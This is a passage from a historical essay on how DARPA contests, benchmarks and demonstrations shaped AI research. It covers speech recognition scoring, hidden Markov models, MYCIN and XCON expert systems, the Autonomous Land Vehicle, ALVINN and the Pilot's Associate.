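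Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research gave a harsher account, also quoted by Telepolis. He said Heilmeier doubted the whole AI approach, asked an outside committee of scientists to examine it, and finally settled for "one pound of flesh", the speech programme. Licklider and Denicoff both wanted the research to continue, so neither is a neutral witness, but the workshop minutes support them on the timing. A military buyer also had an obvious reason to hesitate, because Harpy worked only for speakers who kept to an artificial grammar. The 1971 specification was a test of whether researchers could build such a machine, but Heilmeier wanted to know who would use it.

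### The return of funding, with a score attached

Without agreed scores, funders had to judge research in other ways. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's big AI programme of the 1980s. Some managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so those managers looked for clues in a speaker's body language, nervousness and perspiration.

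Accounts differ on who replaced this with common task evaluations in speech. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who proposed a competition in 1985. They say Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first one in 1987. Mark Liberman instead attributes the idea to Wayne and dates the return of funding to 1986. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, also names Wayne but gives the date only as "mid-1980s". The dates are compatible if Sears made his proposal in 1985, funding returned in 1986 and the first contest took place in 1987, but the accounts still disagree about who deserves credit. Koch and Peterson's version is hard to dismiss because they interviewed DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the evaluations, but Liberman was working in the field at the time.

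For speech, the shared data were transcribed recordings, and NIST scored each system on other recordings that DARPA had held back. Sears proposed giving the grant to the winner and requiring everyone to explain their methods to the others.

This addressed many of Pierce's complaints. Researchers could no longer choose test sentences that suited their systems or score their own results, and comparing methods on the same recordings made each entry more like an experiment. Some researchers disliked the change, and one told Liberman that it was like being in first grade again. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups took part without funding.

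The usual score in these tests was the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says the ten words "Show me every ship that left the port on Monday", and the system prints "Show me every chip that left port on a Monday". The output has one substitution ("chip" for "ship"), one deletion ("the") and one insertion ("a"), so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30%.

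Only the first of these mistakes would spoil a search for ships, but all three count equally toward the word error rate. The 1976 measure would not have counted the other two as long as the program sent the right query. Anyone with a transcript can compute a word error rate, whatever the system is for, so it was convenient for comparing many teams. Teams no longer got credit when a program understood a request despite mishearing it, although knowledge of the topic still helped if it led to better guesses about the words.

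Some researchers doubted that the two goals could be separated. A Bell Labs paper, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), distinguished transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding, which turns it into the right action. It described the uses of pure transcription as rather artificial and suggested that even those might not be achievable without some grasp of the message. Contrary to this second claim, statistical systems with no explicit account of meaning later became good enough at transcription to sell as dictation products.

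### Hidden Markov models and the contests of 1987 and 1988

The statistical systems in these contests used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of states, such as the sounds that make up a word. The states are "hidden" because the computer observes only slices of audio. Each state produces different kinds of audio with different probabilities. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state, not on earlier ones.

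To choose between "ship" and "chip", for example, a program can calculate how probable the recording would be under each word. Suppose the audio begins with two slices of hiss and then a vowel, and that the models contain these numbers:

| First sound | Chance that a slice is hiss | Chance of staying in this sound | Chance of moving on to the vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sh" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "ch" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

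For "ship", the speaker produces hiss, stays, produces hiss again and moves on, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.15. For "chip", the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.05. The rest of the two words sounds the same, so "ship" is nearly three times as likely as "chip" to produce this audio. If "ship" is also twice as common as "chip" after the word "every", the program multiplies that ratio by two, which makes the odds almost six to one for "ship".

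Training calculates these probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write them by hand. It starts from a rough guess, uses it to estimate which slices of the recordings came from which state, recalculates the probabilities from that division, and repeats. The estimates generally get better with more recordings, whereas a rule-based system improves mainly when an expert thinks of another rule.

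Many experts disliked the approach. Linguists knew that sentences contain dependencies that a simple Markov process cannot capture. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Huang and colleagues reply that the model only approximates language as a Markov process, and that if some fact about the earlier words matters, the designer can add states that record it.

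Koch and Peterson report that the first contest, in 1987, pitted a rule-based system from Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon against a hidden Markov model from BBN. BBN's model won by a small margin, which surprised everyone and could have been luck. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson argue that two years of contests settled a question that qualitative debate had not.

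Huang and colleagues, who include Reddy himself, give no scores, and their account of the winners' and losers' methods needs some care. They write that Reddy's group developed a system called Sphinx in 1987, built on hidden Markov models. Carnegie Mellon was therefore already working on the statistical approach the year its rule-based entry lost. The contests may have ended an argument that the statisticians were already winning, and they certainly made the result visible outside the laboratories concerned. They probably redirected research most among teams that had not yet tried the method.

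Once scores improved, the organisers made the task harder. A chart in Huang and colleagues' article starts in 1988 with people reading aloud from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, then moves on to 5,000 and 20,000 words, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Each new task began with a high error rate that fell over the following years, so DARPA had evidence of progress and a reason to keep funding the research.

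### From scored competitions to deep learning

Koch and Peterson argue that these contests did much more than determine the method used for speech. In their history, funders gave early AI researchers money and freedom, and the researchers split into schools that could not settle their disagreements. After the money ran out in the 1980s, DARPA made researchers compete on tasks it chose, and judged them by predictive accuracy. Competitions and shared benchmarks spread to document search and computer vision, and a top score gradually became more important than a new theory for publishing at the leading conferences. Koch and Peterson think this prepared the field for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, because such networks are very good at raising accuracy and poor at qualities the benchmarks did not measure, such as explanation, simplicity and efficient use of data.

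Koch and Peterson identify the turning point as the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images labelled with the objects in them. A neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics cards and expanded it from three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters to eight layers and 60 million. Koch and Peterson conclude that the contest rewarded size more than a new idea. Afterwards, the safest way to get a paper accepted was to improve the current best network slightly.

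The study relies on archives, 45 interviews and a count of publications. The interviewees include DARPA and NIST staff from the 1980s, inventors of statistical methods, and researchers at companies such as Google and Apple. The count is based on a search for keywords tied to five approaches in 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

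The count is good evidence that the field became more concentrated. It is weaker evidence that scoring was the cause, because it begins six years after the first speech contest and includes no period without contests for comparison. The years from 1993 to 2012 fit poorly with the simplest form of the thesis. Researchers were already competing on accuracy, yet they pursued several approaches, including some popular ones that were fairly easy to interpret. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of readable yes-or-no questions.

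Koch and Peterson answer that reviewers and theorists in those years still rewarded other qualities. Papers often included a "learning curve", which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good even without the top score. Rival methods were also close in accuracy. After 2012 the gap between them became so wide that it outweighed everything else, and tables showing only accuracy largely replaced the curves. On their account, scoring made the field ready to narrow, but it narrowed only once there was a method that could keep winning.

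Koch and Peterson's evidence that explanation lost value comes mostly from what researchers said. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at a leading machine learning conference, compared current deep learning research to "alchemy". They contrasted it with 2007, when fear of the conference's "rigor police" had kept them honest about what they could prove. François Chollet, who built widely used deep learning software at Google, told Koch and Peterson that the field had no real theory and was doing engineering, not science. These are opinions from researchers chosen for their prominence, but they come from inside the field and are consistent with the change in what papers reported.

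Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected the complaint at the time. He argued that staying with a weaker method because it has a theory is like searching for lost car keys under a street light when you dropped them elsewhere. His defence is reasonable if the goal is to recognise speech or images as accurately as possible, but less convincing where someone has to know why a system gave an answer.

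### Statistical work without a contest

IBM is a useful test of how much the contests mattered. Erman and colleagues mention that by 1976 the company was funding its own speech research, which relied less on grammar and a restricted topic than ARPA's teams did. They note that people called this work speech *recognition*, as distinct from understanding. IBM's researchers published a well-known paper on the statistical approach in 1983, according to KubeDojo, two years before Sears's proposal. One of them, Robert Mercer, said "There is no data like more data" in 1985.

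The mathematics was older still. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the hidden Markov approach to government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s. The National Research Council attributes many of the abilities of later speech systems to early work by statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists, many of whom did not think of themselves as AI researchers. DARPA's scored contests can help to explain why university groups that depended on DARPA took up statistical speech recognition so quickly, but they cannot explain why the approach existed or why a company with its own money believed in it.

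Hardware and data explain more of the timing. Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that hidden Markov models had looked unpromising earlier because computers were too weak and digital recordings too scarce to train them, and Dragon's slowness in 1974 fits this. Huang and colleagues say the most important force in the field's progress has been statistical learning, supported by computing power and very large amounts of training data. According to Koch and Peterson, neural networks took over because they gained more than their rivals from graphics cards and large data sets, and their later growth depended on companies such as Google and Facebook, which had plenty of both.

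Computing power came largely from outside the contests, but the contest system supplied some of the data. NIST and the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that distributes language recordings and texts, gave researchers around the world shared collections for training and testing. Each collection was used to score systems and also provided the data that statistical methods needed. Rule-based teams could use the recordings to check their rules, while statistical teams could use every additional hour of speech to improve their estimates directly.

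## Expert systems: when a program's explanations helped to sell it

Rule-based programs lost to statistical ones in speech recognition, but companies in the early 1980s were eager to use them for other work. An expert system is a program that applies human specialists' rules to problems in a narrow field. Its builders interview the specialists and write down what they learn as if-then rules, and a separate general program selects which rules to apply.

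A group at Stanford began MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Allen Newell, in his *Foreword* to a book about the project, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems", though the laboratory considered DENDRAL, its earlier chemistry program, to be the original. MYCIN could show a doctor the rules behind its questions and conclusions. Its developers assumed that doctors would not ask a computer for advice if they could not examine its reasoning.

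### Tracing a MYCIN rule

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules with conclusions about its identity and checked whether each rule's conditions held. It used other rules to check some conditions and asked the doctor about the rest.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, trace one such chain. Rule 003 could help identify the bacterium, but only if MYCIN knew which family it belonged to, so the program turned to Rule 037. In everyday language, that rule has four conditions:

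- the bacterium is Gram-negative, meaning that it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory test
- it is rod-shaped
- it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen
- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital

If all four conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

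When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, a doctor could type WHY to see Rule 037, with three conditions already established and a fourth that depended on the answer. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 003, which showed that MYCIN needed the organism's family to identify it. HOW explained conclusions that MYCIN had already reached. If the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the bacterium was facultative, it cited Rule 027, which had given that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that the bacterium grew only without oxygen, a certainty of 0.2. If the doctor asked about the Gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

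These numbers measure how strongly to believe a conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the conclusion's number by the certainty of the least certain condition. Here the least certain condition is oxygen, at 0.8, so if the doctor is sure of the other three, Enterobacteriaceae gets 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

The program needed little extra code to explain itself. The developers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, and the program kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down the tree to answer HOW, so the doctor saw the rule that had actually led the program to ask its question.

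### The 1979 evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges were not blinded. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in a medical journal in 1979, describes a stricter test. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, seven from Stanford physicians, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

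| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated Stanford faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN beat the best-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. That is good evidence that it could match Stanford's specialists at this task, but only weak evidence that it was better. All the scores were low because the judges disagreed. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's advice.

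The developers had much less control over this test than Dostert had over his translation demonstration in 1954, since they neither chose the cases nor judged the answers. But MYCIN worked from a written summary, which helped it because doctors had already examined the patient and recorded the findings. The judges saw only the prescriptions, in a standard format, so MYCIN's explanations could not have improved its score. Nobody scored the explanations themselves, something later contests in explainable AI tried to do.

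### What doctors said they wanted

The best evidence that explanation mattered to users is a survey by Teach and Shortliffe, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. In 1980 they asked physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2, and 146 replied. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment ranked third from last, at −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked next to last, at −0.45.

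Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey does not establish this, because the physicians never had to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was right more often. They were asked whether a program should *never* make a mistake, which few doctors would demand of a colleague, but none of the 15 statements was about whether it should be as accurate as a specialist.

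The doctors sampled were also inclined to favor such systems. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by people who built such systems. The other 61 worked at Stanford or were affiliated with it, and were the 41% of a random sample who returned the form. Edward Shortliffe had himself created MYCIN. Still, the different groups of doctors agreed closely on the requirements, and those who took the course ranked explanation first again afterwards.

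### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

MYCIN's developers never tried it on hospital wards. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. One was that most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would also have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to its questions, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy machine, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, gives the usual number of questions as 50 or 60.

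In late 1978 the developers stopped developing MYCIN, partly because two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and they preferred to work on a new system. They kept MYCIN running for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge out of date, though an audience could still have watched it reason fluently through an old case.

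The new system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy. This time the developers studied how the clinic worked before they designed anything. ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in, took five to seven minutes to use, and went into limited use at Stanford in May 1981. This change of research direction is well documented, and it happened because the developers had thought about a doctor's working day, not because of the blinded test or a funder's demand.

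### XCON at Digital

The most celebrated commercial system did the less glamorous job of checking computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers put together VAX computers from hundreds of optional components. A typical order had about 90 parts, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. Digital had tried several times to automate the checking and failed.

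In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how Digital came to pay for a rule-based program, called R1 at Carnegie Mellon and XCON at Digital. In December 1978 he and a colleague asked for funding. The manager responsible, Herb Shanzer, wanted to believe them but would not pay, so they offered to build a prototype first. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In April 1979 McDermott showed it to about 60 people at Digital, who received it with "guarded enthusiasm". None was convinced that it could ever handle really complex orders, but the company agreed to fund it.

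This is unusually good evidence that a demonstration secured money, because the same company had declined to pay four months earlier. The account is McDermott's own, but it is not especially flattering. The Pentagon played a smaller part through DARPA, which had sponsored research on the programming language he used to write the rules.

Digital then required the program to configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September and to be easy to correct when it failed. McDermott delivered it a day and a half early, with about 750 rules. Six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that Digital's own staff did not normally work out. The test was demanding because it used real orders that McDermott had not chosen, but the team also developed the program during it, fixing the errors found in each batch of ten orders before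 the experts checked the next.

XCON went into regular use in January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, an unsigned summary on a Middlesex University website, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. The page adds that "it was reckoned" to save Digital $25 million a year, without identifying who made the estimate. The order count is more reliable, because any estimate of savings depends on assumptions about what Digital would have done without the program.

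XCON was easier to put into use than MYCIN because somebody at Digital already had to check every order. Its success did not depend on explanations, because the experts judged the configurations, and an engineer could tell whether a part fitted without knowing which rule had put it there.

### The boom and what the demonstrations left out

According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, around 1982 the popular press took up AI, Japan made it the focus of a national computing project, and American corporations became interested in building expert systems. Polit worked on AI at Digital, which had become the standard example of a company using it successfully. Military funders were interested too, and DARPA's projects included the Pilot's Associate, an advisory system for fighter pilots.

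Explanations helped persuade these buyers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by MYCIN's developers, says that potential users and managers who could follow a program's reasoning on several test cases would be more likely to trust it on new ones. That is plausible, but it is a risky way to judge a program, because a sensible chain of rules on a familiar case does not show what the program will do when no rule applies. MYCIN once accepted John McCarthy's answer that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient.

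McDermott's choice of problem shows how much a program's adoption could depend on a narrow domain. He nearly began with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many supported components as the VAX and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if he had, the company would probably never have adopted the program. Even for the VAX, the 250 rules in the demonstration were only a third of what the program needed a few months later, because handling the exceptions took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

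Someone watching a prototype of an expert system would not have seen how much it would cost to maintain. XCON had about 1,000 rules when Digital's staff took over its maintenance, which they managed only after about a year and with much help from Carnegie Mellon. By the mid-1980s it had 2,500. Polit considered maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system, because every new product required new rules and a system that nobody updated soon became obsolete. Digital trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

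Digital eventually had to restructure the program. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), whose subtitle refers to "the Problems of a VERY Large Rule-Base", examined whether a new version would be easier to maintain. According to the Middlesex summary, restoring the system's operation took expensive rewriting.

The boom ended in the late 1980s. The market for Lisp machines, specialised computers on which many companies developed expert systems, collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations became able to run the same software. That part of the decline came from changes in hardware and is little evidence of whether rules worked. Maintenance better explains the disappointment with the programs themselves. Polit had already warned companies against inflated expectations while XCON was doing well.

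### Did explanation win support in its own right?

The program's explanations grew out of a debugging command called RULE, which Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting the group realised that if the rule were displayed in English, a doctor could see why the program was asking a question. The developers admit that explanation was not a primary focus of their original plan.

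In 1973, Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay on a program that advised on kidney failure. The program made good decisions using probabilities and values, but Gorry argued that experts could not use or improve such a program unless it explained its decisions in terms they understood. The essay impressed the Stanford group, which made explanation a major focus of its work for the next two years, although no survey or clinical trial yet supported Gorry's argument.

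Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, acknowledge funding from ARPA, the National Institutes of Health and a federal bureau for health services research. But the grants also supported MYCIN in general, so they do not show that anyone was paying specifically for explanations. The Kaiser Family Foundation's support for the physician survey is more relevant. The developers say the survey's result is why they stayed committed to research on explanation, so this is a fairly clear case in which evidence about users kept work on interpretability going.

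Rules made explanations much easier to add. A group that already had a working rule-based program could add a basic WHY command by translating the program's rules, a shortcut that builders of statistical programs lacked. Explanation therefore gave symbolic AI a selling point, but there is little sign that anyone chose rules over a more accurate method to get it.

### What a readable rule leaves out

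William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, and he reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanations could do surprisingly little for a student. One rule is not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so a student who asked why could only get the rule again. A doctor deciding whether to make an exception would also need the reason.

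The order of the rules also affected what MYCIN checked first. It checked whether a patient was an alcoholic before it checked for steroids if the alcohol rule had the lower number, and rules were numbered only by when someone had entered them. The order of conditions within a rule, however, often reflected a medical strategy, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether bacteria caused it. The rule's author had not written that strategy down, so MYCIN could not explain it.

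XCON had a similar difficulty. When several rules applied at once, it generally chose the most specific one, so adding a rule for a special case could stop an older rule from running. McDermott found this convenient because he could add an exception without rewriting the general rule. But an engineer reading the general rule alone could not tell when the program would use it.

The readable rules were still useful because a specialist could spot a wrong one and correct it, and MYCIN's developers relied on explanations to do this. Clancey went further and made the medical strategy explicit in a successor called NEOMYCIN. Its reasoning followed general strategies that applied to many diseases, so translating its rules into English no longer produced useful explanations, and the researchers had to design new explanations.

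## Strategic Computing and the desert race: driving and flying for DARPA

Digital paid for XCON because it already had orders to check. DARPA's managers had a harder case to make to Congress in the early 1980s, because they wanted money for machine intelligence that nobody had built yet.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's information processing office, thought that microelectronics, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million on them over six years, and this proposal grew into the Strategic Computing programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, disagreed about what to promise in return. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, so it is not an official history, though much of it relies on participants' memories.

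Kahn wanted to fund general technology and let the uses emerge. He said demanding specific uses in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. Cooper had privately sounded out members of Congress and their aides. They liked the idea, but he learned he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to get so much new money. He decided to name military systems and give dates for them.

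Cooper got his way. When Kahn went into hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had joined the agency the month before, lead a rewrite of the plan. Kahn then agreed to supply the timetables, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the report. The plan of October 1983 named three systems, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes as intended to appeal to the military services:

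- for the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could scout across 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h
- for the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics
- for the Navy, a "battle management" system that would help commanders track ships and plan operations

The planners worked backwards from these uses to the technology they required. They estimated, for example, that the vehicle's vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, when existing machines could run 30 to 40 million. Contractors therefore had to start building the vehicle before researchers had produced the computers and software it was supposed to use.

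Congress committed money to the programme before anyone had a vehicle to show. If Cooper judged Congress correctly, a timetable of future demonstrations secured the funding. Nobody asked for the money on Kahn's terms, so Cooper's judgement went untested.

### The land vehicle and its schedule

The Army had not asked for a robot scout. Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so DARPA switched to land. Clinton Kelly, who had helped Cooper define the three applications and oversaw the land vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what a vehicle could do and by when. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, then agreed to a compromise that they still thought was too hard. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army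 Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990.

DARPA wanted a large aerospace company in charge, and in August 1984 it gave Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract. Bids for such work did not always emphasize technical ideas. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls being asked to improve a 300-page proposal for the project that described the problem, the company and the management plan but included no technical approach.

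Martin Marietta built an eight-wheeled vehicle about three metres high, with a video camera and room for racks of computers. Its software sorted the points of each camera image into road and not-road, traced the road's edges, and calculated a line of points down the middle. Another program compared this line with earlier ones, rejected it if it looked unreliable, and planned the vehicle's path.

The program sorted points by colour. Suppose it counts a point as road if its blue value is at least as high as its red value. Grey asphalt with red 100 and blue 110 passes, and brown dirt with red 150 and blue 100 fails. In the redder light of evening, the same asphalt might measure red 130 and blue 100, and the program would mistake it for dirt until an engineer changed the rule. The real rule was more elaborate, but the National Research Council notes that engineers had to tune it by hand for different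 roads and conditions.

Late in 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the one originally planned as the first. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with congressional budget hearings. All the main road tests took place at the company's site near Denver.

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight paved road, steering without vision for at most 25% of the time | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 m under visual control |
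| November 1985 | Drive straight at 10 km/h, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, turn round at a junction and return, using vision throughout | Passed |
| 1986 | Follow a longer road | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| November 1987 | Follow a road and steer around plastic rubbish bins | Average 14 km/h, top speed 20 km/h |

The vehicle did steer itself, and its speed rose nearly sixfold in two and a half years, but it was much less reliable than the table suggests. It was confused by shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road, and, in autumn, the low sun glittering off polished pebbles in the road surface. It could behave differently from one day to the next.

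### What the deadlines did to the research

The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following methods. The first worked in the laboratory, but on the real road its output sometimes showed the road folding back underneath itself. The replacement assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, which made it quick but inaccurate on hills. Another method handled hills but failed on curves. Maryland then found one that handled both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, and Martin Marietta postponed it until a later phase.

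An observer from BDM, a company that supported the programme, worried that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin Marietta to cut corners, for instance by using the flat-ground method. A subcontractor's method for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked only on roads, and the company could not test it in a car park. After the first demonstration, Martin Marietta's own engineers concluded that they had spent too much time on things it did not require.

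The company was also supposed to let university researchers test new software on the vehicle, but it had little time for them. Its staff ran more than 400 tests of their own in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Researchers had to travel to Denver because the site was not on the ARPANET, the network that linked the universities. Their programs also had to be converted to run on the site's computers. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that engineering and demos would subvert the programme's scientific goals. The emphasis on speed was a particular problem because some research, such as how best to divide an image into objects, is easier on a slow vehicle.

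Relations later improved. Martin Marietta enrolled one of its employees in Thorpe's research programme, and in 1986 began installing Carnegie Mellon's software for planning paths and detecting obstacles. In the summer of 1987 researchers from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle for the first drive across open country guided by sensors and a digital map. In about a year of such trials it averaged no more than 5 km/h, while a person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h. The vehicle completed roughly three-quarters of its runs, on routes chosen to exclude obstacles too small for it to detect.

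On 6 November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to combine for the next demonstration. DARPA then dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a test bed. It cancelled the project in April 1988. The Army still had no requirement for a robot scout, and one officer complained that the big white vehicle would be an easy target.

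This is unusually direct evidence that a demonstration schedule changed technical choices, because people inside the programme complained about it at the time and DARPA abandoned the schedule after hearing them. Kanade had a stake in the matter, since his university ran a rival vehicle. But Roland and Shiman reach the same conclusion from the records and interviews, arguing that the vehicle stifled the technology it was supposed to advance. Good Science Project takes a more favourable view in an essay on the three applications, arguing that the vehicle did more for later research than the other two because it exposed the weaknesses of existing vision methods on a real road. Both views can be true, since researchers can learn a lot from a machine even when its builders have no time to fix it properly.

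Passing the tests did not protect the budget either. In the first half of 1986, after two successful demonstrations, general cuts in government spending reduced Strategic Computing funding for DARPA's main computing offices from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

### A slower van with a neural network

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had expected Martin Marietta to be too busy with demonstrations to try risky ideas. With his support, Carnegie Mellon built its own vehicle, the Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. Thorpe said it had "onboard power, onboard computers, onboard sensors, and onboard graduate students". In early tests it moved at ten centimetres per second, too slow to meet any of Martin Marietta's milestones.

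One of those graduate students, Dean Pomerleau, published a different way of steering in 1988. His program, ALVINN, was a neural network with a middle layer, a kind researchers had learned to train in the 1980s. It took in a camera image and produced a steering direction. While a person drove, the program compared its output with the driver's steering and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference, so nobody had to write a rule for the colour of asphalt. The National Research Council reports that ALVINN raised road speeds to more than 80 km/h by 1991, the speed the 1983 planners had wanted by 1990.

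So a statistical method succeeded on the university van after DARPA had spent more than $13 million on a vehicle with hand-tuned vision. Roland and Shiman add that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. But ALVINN arrived too late for Martin Marietta to use on the larger vehicle, so the demonstrations were not what kept it off. Speed is also weak evidence of which method was better. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h in the 1980s with simple hand-designed detectors for road edges, but they drove on the autobahn, where roads are wide and well marked, and their car had no obstacle detection.

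### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force, unlike the Army, wanted its system. In early 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to pay half the costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

Banks and Lizza (1991), who worked on the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, describe it as a set of cooperating expert systems. Two assessed the situation and the state of the aircraft, two planned, and another communicated with the pilot.

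In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as events changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. Good Science Project reports that the program took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so advice that a pilot needed within ten seconds would have taken a minute. The developers were not alarmed, because they had not used the fastest machines available and expected parallel computers to be ready by about 1990.

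The demonstration impressed the Air Force, which told Lockheed to aim for a system that could help fly real missions within three years. Another demonstration in November 1989 included less perfect sensor data. But the project had stalled by about 1991, and the system never reached an operational cockpit.

Slow computers were only part of the reason. The program could not reliably recognise some enemy manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up relative to each other. Its expert systems also worked toward separate goals and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced that problem by giving the systems a shared chart of the pilot's likely plans and goals. Good Science Project quotes Banks and Lizza's conclusion that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They also said that the lack of methods for verifying such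 systems was quickly becoming a problem. A simulator audience could see the program give good advice about a fuel valve, but an air force would also want to know that it would never give disastrous advice in an untested situation.

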